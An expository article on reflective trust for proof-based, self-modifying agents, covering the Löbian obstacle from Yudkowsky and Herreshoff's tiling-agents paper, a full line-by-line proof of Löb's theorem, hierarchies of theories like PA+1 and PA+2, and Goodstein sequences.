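# Reflective trust: when an agent's beliefs about its own program license its actions

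## Agents that act on proofs and can read their own program

Reflective trust is the requirement that an agent able to examine its own program should not come to distrust that program's actions or reject the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed this requirement in a 2013 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They were concerned with programs that rewrite themselves or build other programs. Such a program has to judge code before running it, and that code may well be a near copy of its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reported that their methods did not yet achieve reflective trust. Logicians and decision theorists have since tried other methods, drawn from proof theory, probability theory and decision theory.

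Much of this work starts from a simple kind of agent, a program that acts only when it has proved that acting will achieve its goal.

### A program that waits for a proof

A proof-based agent consists of a goal G, a theory T in which it reasons, and a criterion of action, which is the condition the program checks before acting. In the simplest version, the program performs an action b only after finding a proof in T of the sentence "if this agent performs b, then G results", or b → G for short. It checks candidate proofs one at a time until it finds one for an action on its list, then performs that action. If time runs out first, it does nothing.

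Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes the same agent as a machine whose rules license an action once it has verified a given sentence. The verb "license" is common in this literature. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, for example, writes of proof-based agents that license the construction of successors similar to themselves. To license an action or a belief is to supply what the agent's own rules require before it may act or believe. A reason that the rules do not recognise cannot do this, however good it is, and much of the later difficulty follows from that restriction. In this setting, the agent's beliefs are just the theorems it has proved, and it has no degrees of confidence. Agents that reason with probabilities need a separate treatment.

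In a toy case small enough to work through by hand, a machine has two registers (memory cells that each hold a number), both set to 0. The goal is to fill them with two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. The machine scores 20 for success, 0 for leaving the registers alone, and −1,000 for any other setting.

The numbers are 2 and 6. Suppose the agent considers the action b of writing 6 to the first register and 2 to the second. Its theory T contains some arithmetic and a few axioms about the hardware, including that writing a number to a register leaves that number there. If the agent performs b, then by the hardware axioms the first register holds 6 and the second holds 2. By arithmetic, 6 + 2 = 8 and 6 × 2 = 12, so G holds. T therefore proves b → G. This meets the agent's criterion, so it writes the two numbers and collects 20.

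Only the proof counts, so it makes no difference how the agent came to think of 6 and 2. It could have solved an equation, tried every pair in turn, or drawn the numbers at random. The payoffs make it reasonable to require a proof, although the criterion itself doesn't take into account the gain of 20 or the loss of 1,000. An agent that picked blindly among the nine ordered pairs of natural numbers that sum to 8 would be right two times in nine, and would lose about 773 on average. Guessing breaks even only when the chance of success reaches about 98 per cent. An agent that does nothing loses nothing, so it can wait for certainty if certainty is possible.

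### Theories, proofs and the box

*What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) defines a theory as a set of formal sentences closed under logical consequence, which means the set contains everything that follows from its sentences. In practice, one writes down axioms and takes everything that follows from them. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and the last line is the theorem. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", where φ (the Greek letter phi) stands for any sentence.

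The standard theory for this purpose is Peano arithmetic (PA), which concerns the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a symbol for zero and a symbol S for "the next number after", so SS0 is the number 2. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). Proving that 2 + 1 = 3 takes two steps. The second axiom turns SS0 + S0 into S(SS0 + 0), and the first turns that into SSS0. Two similar axioms reduce multiplication to repeated addition. With these axioms, the register agent needs three steps to show that 6 + 2 = 8 and eleven to show that 6 × 2 = 12.

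PA also has the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. PA needs induction to prove many general statements. As Oberhoff points out, PA without induction (Robinson arithmetic) cannot prove that x + y always equals y + x, though it can prove the equation for any two particular numbers.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, which for arithmetic is equivalent to never proving 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. If we replace T's correct hardware axiom with the false axiom that the machine always stores one more than the number the agent writes, T remains consistent, because a machine could work that way. But the agent now proves that writing 5 and 1 will achieve the goal. It writes them, the registers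 hold 5 and 1, and the agent loses 1,000. An inconsistent theory would be worse. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the theory would license every action on the list, including writing 7 and 7.

To examine its own reasoning, the agent needs sentences about proofs, but PA has only sentences about numbers. Kurt Gödel solved this problem in 1931 by assigning numbers to formulas and proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the one essential requirement is that the assignment be purely mechanical. Gödel multiplied powers of prime numbers, but Oberhoff recommends using the way computers already store text. A text file is a string of character codes, which can be read as the digits of a single large number. In ASCII, the characters of the formula 0=0 have the codes 48, 61 and 48. Read as digits in base 256, they make the number 3,161,392. A whole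 proof, with a character to mark the end of each line, can be read the same way as a much longer number.

Checking a proof then becomes a calculation on numbers. Oberhoff's checker takes a few lines of pseudocode. It checks each line of a candidate proof in order, and accepts the proof if and only if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines and the last line is the sentence to be proved. Gödel, who had no programming languages, used 46 definitions over four pages to do the same job.

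The notation □φ (read "box phi") says that φ has a proof in the theory under discussion, meaning that there is a number p that the checker accepts as a proof of φ. For example, □(2 + 1 = 3) is true because of the two-step proof above. The formula □(0 = 1) is also a grammatical sentence of arithmetic, but it is false if the theory is consistent. When more than one theory is under discussion, a subscript specifies which one is meant, as in □<sub>PA</sub>φ.

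T ⊢ φ is a mathematician's statement about T, made from outside T, while □φ is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove. The two are easy to confuse, and they are linked in one direction. If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because some number p codes the proof, the checker accepts p after finitely many steps, and T can reproduce those steps.

For the other direction, we would want □φ → φ, which means that if φ is provable, then φ is true. The list of all such sentences, one for every φ, is the soundness schema for T. Weaver notes that consistency is in effect a special case. When φ is 0 = 1, the schema gives "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable. Anyone who thinks T is sound accepts the whole schema. Löb's theorem of 1955 settles how much of it T can prove about itself.

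### How a program can refer to itself

The agent can now reason about proofs, but it must also reason about programs, including its own. Oberhoff's account explains how a theory can do this for programs in general. Even Robinson arithmetic can represent every computable function, so if a program given the input x halts with the output y, the theory proves that it does. The formula that represents the program in the theory serves as its source code. One could even run the program, though extremely slowly, by searching through all possible proofs for a proof of what it outputs.

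A complete description of *itself* looks harder to come by. If a program contained its own full text, the text would have to contain the text, and so on without end. The way out is to store one piece of text and use it twice, once as an instruction and once as a quotation. Consider this order to a typist:

> Type the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Type the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

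A typist who obeys will produce the order itself, complete. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, and one line of the programming language Python is enough for one:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

Here s is a template with a gap marked %r. The last instruction prints the template with a quoted copy of itself in the gap, and the output matches the program character for character. By a 1938 theorem of Stephen Kleene's, any program can be written so that it obtains its own source code and computes with it in any way the programmer chooses. Besides printing the text, it can count the characters or pass them to a theorem prover.

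The same device works for sentences of arithmetic, where it is called the diagonal lemma. For any property B that the theory can express, there is a sentence A such that the theory proves that A is true if and only if A's number has the property B. *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* traces the construction to an English sentence, much like the typist's order, that describes the result of substituting a phrase into itself.

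A sentence or program can refer to itself without contradiction, although the liar paradox, the sentence that declares itself false, has given self-reference a bad reputation. A review essay in Inference (2021) describes self-reference as using a procedure as its own input, and notes that the technique is behind both Gödel's theorems and the liar. The liar's contradiction comes from the word "false". Arithmetic cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, so nobody can write the liar in PA. It can define "is a proof of" and "is the output of", and a sentence or program can consistently apply those notions to itself.

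So the register agent can know exactly what its own program is. Let the number a code that program. T can express "program a performs b", and it can prove facts about a from the code, as it can for any other program. The code has a single instruction that triggers an action, and that instruction runs only after the checker has accepted a proof. From this T can prove that if the agent performs b, then □(b → G), so the agent has a proof of a correct and general statement of its own criterion for acting.

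An outside observer can go further and show that whatever this agent does achieves its goal, without working out in advance which action it will choose. The agent performs b only if T proves b → G. T is sound, so b → G is true, and when the agent performs b, G results. To make the same argument about itself inside T, the agent has to get from □(b → G) to b → G, which requires an instance of the soundness schema for T itself.

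### Why theorem provers

No one proposed to build this agent; Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a model simple enough to show the difficulty in self-trust clearly, as something one can prove or refute. First-order logic (the formal language of PA) had well-developed tools for reasoning about its own proofs. They thought it suited to describing a computer chip, where every memory cell has a definite state, but not most of the world. Patrick LaVictoire gave a similar account in the report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, writing that the logic is useful where "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe" and where researchers want clean proofs about model problems.

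There was also a more practical reason for the choice, which is that even small risks of disaster add up when a program rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the chance of at least one corruption over a thousand rewrites is about 63 per cent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind, but proving it safe from true axioms does not, however many rewrites there are. And a program's changes to its own code take place inside a chip, where exact reasoning is most likely to work.

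Yudkowsky defended the model's distance from real systems by comparing the problem to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from being able to build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not say how to play perfectly even with unlimited power would be confused about the game itself, and would have no hope of building a player with limited power. He allowed that self-modifying AI might not be analogous. The comparison is fair, but it leaves open whether a difficulty in the simple model comes from self-trust itself or just from the rule that an agent may act only on a proof. The second is possible, since people rely on their own reasoning every day without a proof that it is sound.

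Jürgen Schmidhuber intended one system related to this model, the Gödel machine, as a design. It is a program that contains a theorem prover and may rewrite any part of its own code, including the prover, once it has proved that the change is worth making. In the discussion beneath *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a reader asked whether the Gödel machine escapes the obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe, and the reply was that it does not.

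## What the demand for reflective trust says

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff demand that an agent not distrust or reject the program composing it, and that its beliefs about its own construction license its beliefs, or at least its actions. The first requirement alone would be easy to satisfy. The register agent would never distrust itself if its programmers stopped it from reading its own code, or added a line that made it skip the question of whether to trust itself. The second requirement rules this out, because the agent has to examine how it is built and find that its construction licenses what it believes, or at least what it does.

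### What the agent examines, and what it might reject

The agent's program includes everything that determines what the agent does: the goal, the theory, the proof checker, the criterion of action, the list of actions and the code that turns an accepted proof into a movement. It need not include everything the machine runs. The register agent, for example, doesn't need to trust the code that suggests numbers to try, because the checker rejects any suggestion that lacks a proof. At worst, that code fails to suggest a good number and the agent does nothing.

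This convenience disappears once the agent works with probabilities. Suppose an agent accepts any bet with an expected payout of at least $20, and is offered a fair coin bet that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails. The expected payout is $30, so the agent accepts. If its suggesting part has already seen the coin land tails and does not pass this on, the agent takes a bet it would otherwise have refused. New information can cancel this kind of licence, but it cannot invalidate a proof. So a probabilistic agent that examines its program must also examine the part that selects its evidence.

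An agent distrusts an action of its program if, on reflection, it finds no licence for that action. It need not believe that the action will fail. The register agent's theory gives it no reason to think that 6 and 2 are the wrong numbers, but the agent cannot infer "this works" from "my program found a proof that this works". Rejecting the program means doing something about it, such as rewriting it, switching it off or handing control to another.

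An agent may distrust all of its program's actions and keep the program anyway, because it has no proof that any replacement would do better. Or it may find no fault with any action and still want a replacement, because the program is slow and runs out of time on problems that a faster one would solve. The demand for reflective trust forbids giving up a program for lack of a way to vouch for it. It can hardly forbid replacing a program with a faster one, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that improve themselves.

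### Licensed beliefs and licensed actions

The phrase "or at least its actions" allows two readings. On the strong reading, an agent that knows its program would prove φ may believe φ, which amounts to having the soundness schema for its own theory. On the weak reading, the agent may act as its program would act on a proof of φ, whether or not it can believe φ.

Weaver notes that the sentence A that the machine must verify before acting may have only astronomically long proofs, even though a short proof shows that one exists. The machine then knows that it could prove A (□A), but without the soundness schema it cannot infer A from □A, so it cannot act. Weaver concludes that the machine "cannot even trust itself".

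Such sentences are easy to construct. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence R that is equivalent in PA to the claim that R has no PA proof shorter than a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) symbols. If R had such a proof, R would be false, and a finite check could verify this, so PA would prove both R and its negation. So if PA is consistent, R is true and every proof of it is at least a googol symbols long. Such a proof exists, because PA can prove R by checking every shorter string, but no machine will ever write it out. PA nevertheless has a short proof of □R. If R has a proof shorter than a googol symbols, then R is provable. If it has none, the exhaustive check is a proof of R.

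Weaver fixes this by changing the rule so that whenever A licenses an action, □A licenses it too. The machine can now act on the short proof of □R. It meets the weak reading because it can do everything a proof of R would have allowed, but it fails the strong one because it still cannot assert R.

The missing belief limits the machine less than one might expect. If the machine has proved □A and A → B, it can prove □B, so it can also act on whatever B licenses. The problem arises with disjunctions. Weaver, following a suggestion from the mathematician Cameron Freer, points out that the machine might prove "A or □A" without proving either A or □A.

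The consistency of PA is an example. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA is inconsistent, it proves that it is consistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "PA is consistent, or PA proves that PA is consistent". But PA cannot prove the first half, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and if PA is sound it cannot prove the second half either. A machine whose action depends on the consistency of PA would have a licence if it could prove either half. It can prove only that at least one half is true, so it does nothing. It would still do nothing if □□A, □□□A and so on also counted as licences.

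Accounts of the subject don't always distinguish the two readings. *Tiling Agents* is a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared. It bases trust between agents that share their axioms on a formal proof that every later agent's conclusions will be true. This is the strong reading, applied to an agent's descendants. A proof that their actions will succeed would satisfy the weak reading.

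### From PA+2 down to PA

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example of failure uses a short sequence of theories. PA+1 is PA with the soundness schema for PA added as axioms, and PA+2 is PA+1 with the soundness schema for PA+1 added. Weaver states the schema for formulas with number variables as well as for sentences. In this form, if PA+1 proves that PA proves each A(n), it can infer that A(n) holds for every n. None of these theories can prove the whole soundness schema for itself.

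The agent in the example works like the register agent, with PA+2 as its theory. It proves from its source code that if it performs an action b, then □<sub>PA+2</sub>(b → G). To conclude b → G from this, it needs the soundness schema for PA+2, but its axioms include only the schema for PA+1.

The agent then considers the same program with one line changed, so that the checker accepts only proofs in PA+1. If the altered program performs b, then □<sub>PA+1</sub>(b → G). From this, the agent's axioms let it infer b → G, and therefore that G results. Since it cannot draw this conclusion about the program it is running, it changes the line.

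The agent now reasons in PA+1 and can still read its source code. It has the soundness schema for PA but not for PA+1, so it changes the line again. It then reasons in PA, with no added soundness schema, and cannot trust even its own new program. An agent that began in PA+1000 would also end up in PA, after a thousand steps.

The hydra game shows that the agent loses real abilities as it moves down to weaker theories. A hydra is a tree of heads. The player cuts off one head per turn, and the hydra may grow back many copies of the part of the tree that the head was attached to. Every strategy eventually kills every hydra, though it may take an immense number of turns. For each particular height, PA proves that every computable strategy kills every hydra of that height. PA+1 also proves the general statement for all heights, which PA cannot prove.

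Suppose the agent's goal is to light a lamp. Pressing a button starts a program that will read in some hydra not yet chosen, play until the hydra is dead, and then light the lamp. Reasoning in PA+2 or PA+1, the agent can prove that pressing the button achieves the goal. After it demotes itself to PA, it can no longer prove this, so it doesn't press the button.

The agent gave up this ability solely because of what it read in its own code. It had learned nothing about hydras or lamps and had found no error in its axioms. An observer who accepts that PA is sound has every reason to accept PA+1 and PA+2 too.

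The example also assumes that the agent holds its current program to the standard it would apply to a new one. A basic proof-based agent has no such rule. It acts on the proofs it finds, regardless of what it fails to prove about itself, and it would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite achieves G. A designer might well add the rule to an agent that has to choose between versions of its own code. The demand for reflective trust forbids an agent to reject its program or to distrust its actions. Without the rule, the agent no longer rejects its program, but it still distrusts its actions.

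### Three neighbouring demands

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff listed reflective trust alongside three other demands. One of the three, indefinitely tiling trust, requires a design that approves the construction of a highly similar design, which approves another, and so on forever, without trust ever falling below a fixed minimum. An agent that built successors as in the last example would fail this demand, because a parent in PA+2 builds a child in PA+1, which builds a grandchild in PA, and the sequence ends there.

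An agent can meet this demand and still lack reflective trust. Imagine an endless row of theories, each with axioms for the soundness of the next theory in the row but none for its own. An agent that reasons in any of them can approve an agent that reasons in the next, for ever, and every agent in the row can rely on proofs in PA. No agent in the row can vouch for itself. (The obvious way of writing down such a row leads to a contradiction, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found one that is consistent.)

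Reflectively coherent quantified belief means that if an agent believes that, for every number n, it would believe A(n), then it should also believe that A(n) holds for every n. Weaver first sets aside a case in which a machine isn't at fault for failing to believe the general statement. For any given n, the machine can check by calculation whether the first n digits of π contain a hundred 9s in a row. Even if no such run ever appears, there may be no general reason why, and so no proof that covers every n.

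The demand applies only when the agent has proved in advance that it can prove every instance. In the hydra game, for example, PA proves that for every height it can prove that all hydras of that height die. An agent reasoning in PA therefore knows that it could prove the statement for any given height, but it cannot conclude that all hydras die. Accepting □A in place of A doesn't help, because the agent has proved only that each instance is provable and needs to prove that the general statement is. An agent can thus be licensed to act on every sentence that it proves to be provable and still fail this demand.

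Naturalistic trust is trust in other reasoners in the agent's surroundings. Weaver's machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and reports when it has proved A. From the report, the machine can conclude □A but not A. So it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

Relying on an assistant differs from reflective trust. If the machine reasons in PA+1 and the assistant in PA, the machine's axioms let it infer A directly from the assistant's report, so it can rely on the assistant, but it still cannot vouch for its own program. The difference is smaller when the machine and the assistant share a theory. Weaver traces both failures to the missing soundness schema, and changing the rule to accept □A wherever A would suffice fixes both as far as actions go.

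Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed to have achieved indefinitely tiling trust and reflectively coherent quantified belief, but conceded that their methods did not achieve naturalistic trust or reflective trust. Their claim about reflectively coherent quantified belief is false in its strict form. Weaver, who treated the matter as an open question, proved in December 2013 that no consistent theory with the strength of PA and a mechanical list of axioms meets that demand.

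### The program now running and the programs one might build

Reflective trust is easy to confuse with reflective consistency and reflective stability. A decision system is reflectively consistent if it can approve building systems like itself, though it may also approve building others. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it will build only successors that think as it does in that respect.

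The usual example is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold and otherwise does nothing. A satisficer with a threshold of 10 can approve a second satisficer with the same threshold, because the second will either do nothing or act on a plan with an expected score of at least 10. But it can also approve building a maximizer, a program that always picks the plan with the highest expected score, if it expects a score of 30 from the maximizer. The satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent, but its way of choosing is not reflectively stable.

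Wanting paperclips is stable under ordinary circumstances, because an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips expects a successor with a different goal to make fewer of them. Causal decision theory, by contrast, is not even reflectively consistent, because an agent that follows it and has the chance to rewrite itself approves only successors that do not follow it.

Reflective consistency is only weak evidence that a design is good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine a satisficer that has a threshold of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> and finds an action worth 10<sup>16</sup>. It might instead accept a lottery that takes this action with a probability of 30 per cent, does nothing with a probability of 60 per cent, and destroys 10<sup>16</sup> of value with a probability of 10 per cent. The expected score is 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> minus 10<sup>15</sup>, which exactly meets the threshold. The satisficer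 could also approve a successor built to run that lottery, because the expected score would be the same.

Consistency and stability concern programs that an agent might build or turn itself into. Later research on tiling has mostly had the same focus. In *Understanding Trust*, for instance, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on the 2013 paper and ask under what conditions agents keep their properties over time. Reflective trust concerns the program that the agent is running now, and an agent's judgment about that program doesn't determine its judgment about the others. Each agent in the endless row of theories approves a successor of its own kind, so it is reflectively consistent, but it cannot vouch for itself. And a satisficer that objects to nothing its own program does may still replace itself with a maximizer.

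An agent's judgment of a successor is most like its judgment of itself when the successor is an exact copy. To approve a copy, a proof-based agent has to show that whatever the copy does will achieve the goal, which is almost the same thing it would have to show about itself. An agent that cannot approve the copy can decline to build it, but it is already running its own program, and any decision to replace that program will come from the program it cannot approve.

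## Why knowing one's own program is not enough

An agent that has read its own code can prove that it acts only when T, the theory it reasons in, proves that the action will achieve its goal. To conclude that its actions always achieve the goal, the agent would also need to prove that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove this about itself.

### The missing inference

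As before, b is short for "the agent performs b", and G is the goal. The agent can prove the first of these statements and wants the second, for every action b on its list:

> (1) If the agent performs b, then T proves b → G.
>
> (2) If the agent performs b, then G results.

Statement (1) is ordinary knowledge about a program, and T can prove it from the code by induction on the steps of the run. At step 0 the program has not acted. If it has not acted without an accepted proof by step n, it has not done so by step n + 1 either, because the only instructions that write to the registers run after a proof is accepted. The argument does not require predicting which action the agent will take, or knowing that the program is the agent's own. Given the code of another agent built the same way, T would prove the same thing about that agent.

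To get from (1) to (2), the agent needs the sentence □(b → G) → (b → G), an instance of the soundness schema for T. The rest of the argument is elementary logic. The agent may know every line of its program and may have proved that the checker always applies T's rules correctly, but neither establishes that b → G is true if T's axioms and rules prove it.

An obvious remedy is to add the missing sentences as axioms. A theory can refer to its own list of axioms by the same device that lets a program obtain its own source code, so one can define a theory T* as PA plus the sentence □<sub>T*</sub>φ → φ for every φ. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, Weaver said that people would be willing to make this inference, but that building it into a formal system makes the system inconsistent. The inconsistency follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

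### Löb's theorem, line by line

Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that contains PA and whose axioms can be listed mechanically. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence H that is equivalent in T to its own provability, H ↔ □H. Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether H is provable. The answer is not obvious, because H is true if it is provable and false if it is not. T proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

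The Open Logic Project, an open textbook, introduces the proof of Löb's theorem with an argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then if X is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we are supposing that X is true, he exists. This shows that if X is true, Santa Claus exists. That statement is X itself, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

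PA cannot express X, for the same reason it cannot express the liar sentence. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which leaves a gap in the argument, because a proof that Santa Claus's existence is provable is not yet a proof that he exists. The assumption □φ → φ closes this gap.

The proof needs ordinary logic, the diagonal lemma, and three rules about □. The diagonal lemma gives, for any φ, a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). This is the counterpart of X.

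The rule of necessitation is the familiar link from proof to provability: if T proves A, then T proves □A.

For every A and B, T proves the distribution sentence □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Writing a proof of A → B, then a proof of A, then B as the last line gives a proof of B. This is a simple operation on the numbers that code the proofs, and T can prove that it always works.

Internal necessitation is the sentence □A → □□A. T proves it for every A, including sentences that have no proof in T, whereas the rule of necessitation applies only once T has proved A. Internal necessitation holds because T can formalize the reasoning behind the rule, namely that if some number codes a proof of A, then T can prove that it does.

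Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | Half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | Distribution |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | Internal necessitation |
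| 8 | □L → □φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 10 | □L → φ | Lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | L | Line 10 and the other half of line 1 |
| 12 | □L | Necessitation, from line 11 |
| 13 | φ | Lines 10 and 12 |

Lines 1 to 8 hold for every φ, whether or not T has any instance of its own soundness schema. Line 8 in effect gives a way to turn a proof of L into a proof of φ. The assumption enters only at line 9 and lets T go from the provability of φ to φ itself in line 10. Line 10 is the right-hand side of line 1, so T proves L, and the rest follows.

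Löb's theorem has a shorter proof that uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. According to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of lecture notes, Gödel claimed the second theorem at the end of his 1931 paper and outlined a proof. Suppose again that T proves □φ → φ, and add the negation of φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ is false, so it also proves that T does not prove φ. But T does not prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ. Conversely, Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's in which φ is 0 = 1.

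Nothing in the table depends on □ being about arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the standard logics of knowledge and belief obey the same three rules, so they too become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences. It proposes logics that avoid Löb's theorem.

### What the agent can endorse

If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, since a conditional is true whenever its conclusion is. Löb's theorem gives the converse, so T proves □φ → φ for exactly those sentences φ that it proves. If T is consistent, there are therefore sentences for which it can't prove □φ → φ, including every sentence it refutes. T*, which has □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, with □ meaning provability in T* itself, proves 0 = 1 in a few lines.

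The register agent has proved that 6 + 2 = 8. It can therefore prove "if T proves that 6 + 2 = 8, then 6 + 2 = 8", but it gains nothing by doing so. To endorse its general policy of accepting proofs, the agent would need the same assurance about every sentence its checker might accept, including 5 + 1 = 8. Because T refutes 5 + 1 = 8, the sentence "if T proves that 5 + 1 = 8, then 5 + 1 = 8" is equivalent in T to "T does not prove that 5 + 1 = 8". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only if it proves that 5 + 1 = 8, in which case T is inconsistent and the assurance is worthless.

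The agent accepts each proof that passes the check, but it cannot rule out that its checker will one day accept a proof that 5 + 1 = 8. If T is inconsistent, such a proof could lead the agent to write 5 and 1 and lose 1,000. The agent has no evidence that this will happen, and if T is sound, T doesn't prove that it will. The agent therefore cannot settle the question, although anyone who accepts that T is sound can conclude that the checker will never accept such a proof.

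One can avoid the difficulty for a single run by tracing it step by step after the program has finished, and proving in T that it ends with 6 in the first register and 2 in the second. T also proves that these numbers are right, so it proves that this run achieves G. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, because T proves every sentence the argument relies on. But the trace takes at least as long as the run, and it covers no other run. If tomorrow's task has a different sum and product, the agent again starts with no assurance about its program.

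A proof in PA of PA's soundness would be much worse evidence for that soundness than scientific induction is. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, gives a reason for wanting such a proof. People trust PA by induction, because everything it has proved so far has turned out to be true, but induction is sometimes wrong and PA so far has not been. However, if PA were unsound, the proof could be one of its errors. A theory that proves its whole soundness schema also proves 0 = 1, so finding such a proof would be a reason to stop trusting PA.

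Weaver traces a similar difficulty with proof in the informal sense to circularity. The principle that whatever is provable is true implies that all proofs are valid, including any that use the principle itself. Likewise, the soundness axioms of T* apply to every proof in T*, including those that rest entirely on these axioms.

### Climbing to stronger theories

If T cannot prove its own soundness, one can add the soundness schema for T as axioms and get T+1. These axioms cover only proofs in T, which avoids the circularity in T*. If T is sound, the axioms are all true, so T+1 is sound too.

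An outside observer who relies on the soundness of T is in effect reasoning in T+1. An agent that reasons in T+1 can prove statement (2) about the register agent by reading that agent's code, proving (1), and applying the soundness schema for T. But the T+1 agent cannot prove (2) about itself, just as the agent in PA+2 could not. T+1 contains PA and has a mechanical list of axioms, so Löb's theorem applies to it as it did to T. Adding the soundness schema for T+1 only produces T+2, and an agent that reasons in T+2 has the same problem.

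The construction can continue past all the finite steps by using the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. T+ω is the theory whose axioms are those of every T+n. It might seem to prove its own soundness. Every proof is finite, so any proof in T+ω uses axioms from finitely many stages and is already a proof in some T+n, and T+ω has the soundness schema for that T+n.

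T+ω proves that each T+n is sound separately, but it cannot prove the single statement that they are all sound, which it would need to prove its own soundness. If it could, it would prove its own soundness schema and be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Adding the schema gives T+(ω + 1), and the process continues. Löb's theorem applies to every stage an agent could use, because the checker can recognise a stage's axioms only if they can be listed mechanically.

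In a 1962 paper on these sequences of theories, Solomon Feferman showed that every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage along a suitably chosen route through the ordinals. This doesn't help an agent endorse itself, because no program can pick out in general which descriptions of ordinals are genuine, and a wrong description may lead to a theory that proves falsehoods. Even on a good route, each theory's soundness is proved only by a later theory.

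Weaver considers a different kind of extension, adding a truth predicate to the theory T. The agent could then reason that everything T proves is true. But a truth predicate that applies without restriction to sentences containing it leads to the liar paradox. One that applies only to the original language covers proofs in the original system, but not the new proofs that use the predicate. Weaver notes that a truth predicate devised by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which applies to some sentences containing it, does no better. Whatever one adds, Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system.

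An agent finds it harder to judge itself than to judge others because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound, as PA+1 does for PA, but no theory is stronger than itself. The agent can give a successor a weaker theory, but it can't do the same for the program it is already running. The successor's weaker theory also leaves it with fewer abilities, as the hydra game illustrates.

Two agents can't avoid this problem by vouching for each other. Say one reasons in S, which has the soundness schema for T, and the other reasons in T, which has the schema for S. Suppose S proves some sentence φ. The proof can be checked in T, so T proves □<sub>S</sub>φ and, by its schema for S, φ. Since S has the schema for T, φ follows in S from the fact that T proves φ. This whole argument can be carried out in S, so S proves □<sub>S</sub>φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, S is inconsistent, and by the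 same argument so is T.

### Every case provable, but not the general statement

T+ω could prove the soundness of each earlier stage but not of all of them together. Similarly, for some statements about ordinary numbers, PA can prove each individual case but not that the statement holds for every number. Reuben Goodstein described a standard example in 1944.

To build a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, so that no number larger than 2 appears. The number 4, for instance, is 2<sup>2</sup>. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 26. Then write 26 in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again. The result is 41, and the next terms are 60, 83 and 109. The sequence stops if it reaches 0.

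Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it grows for a very long time before coming down to 0, and the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from any starting number.

His proof replaces the base with ω at every step. The number 4, or 2<sup>2</sup>, becomes ω<sup>ω</sup>. The number 26, or 2·3<sup>2</sup> + 2·3 + 2, becomes ω<sup>2</sup>·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41, or 2·4<sup>2</sup> + 2·4 + 1, becomes ω<sup>2</sup>·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals fall at every step even while the numbers rise. A sequence of ordinals cannot fall forever, so the Goodstein sequence must end.

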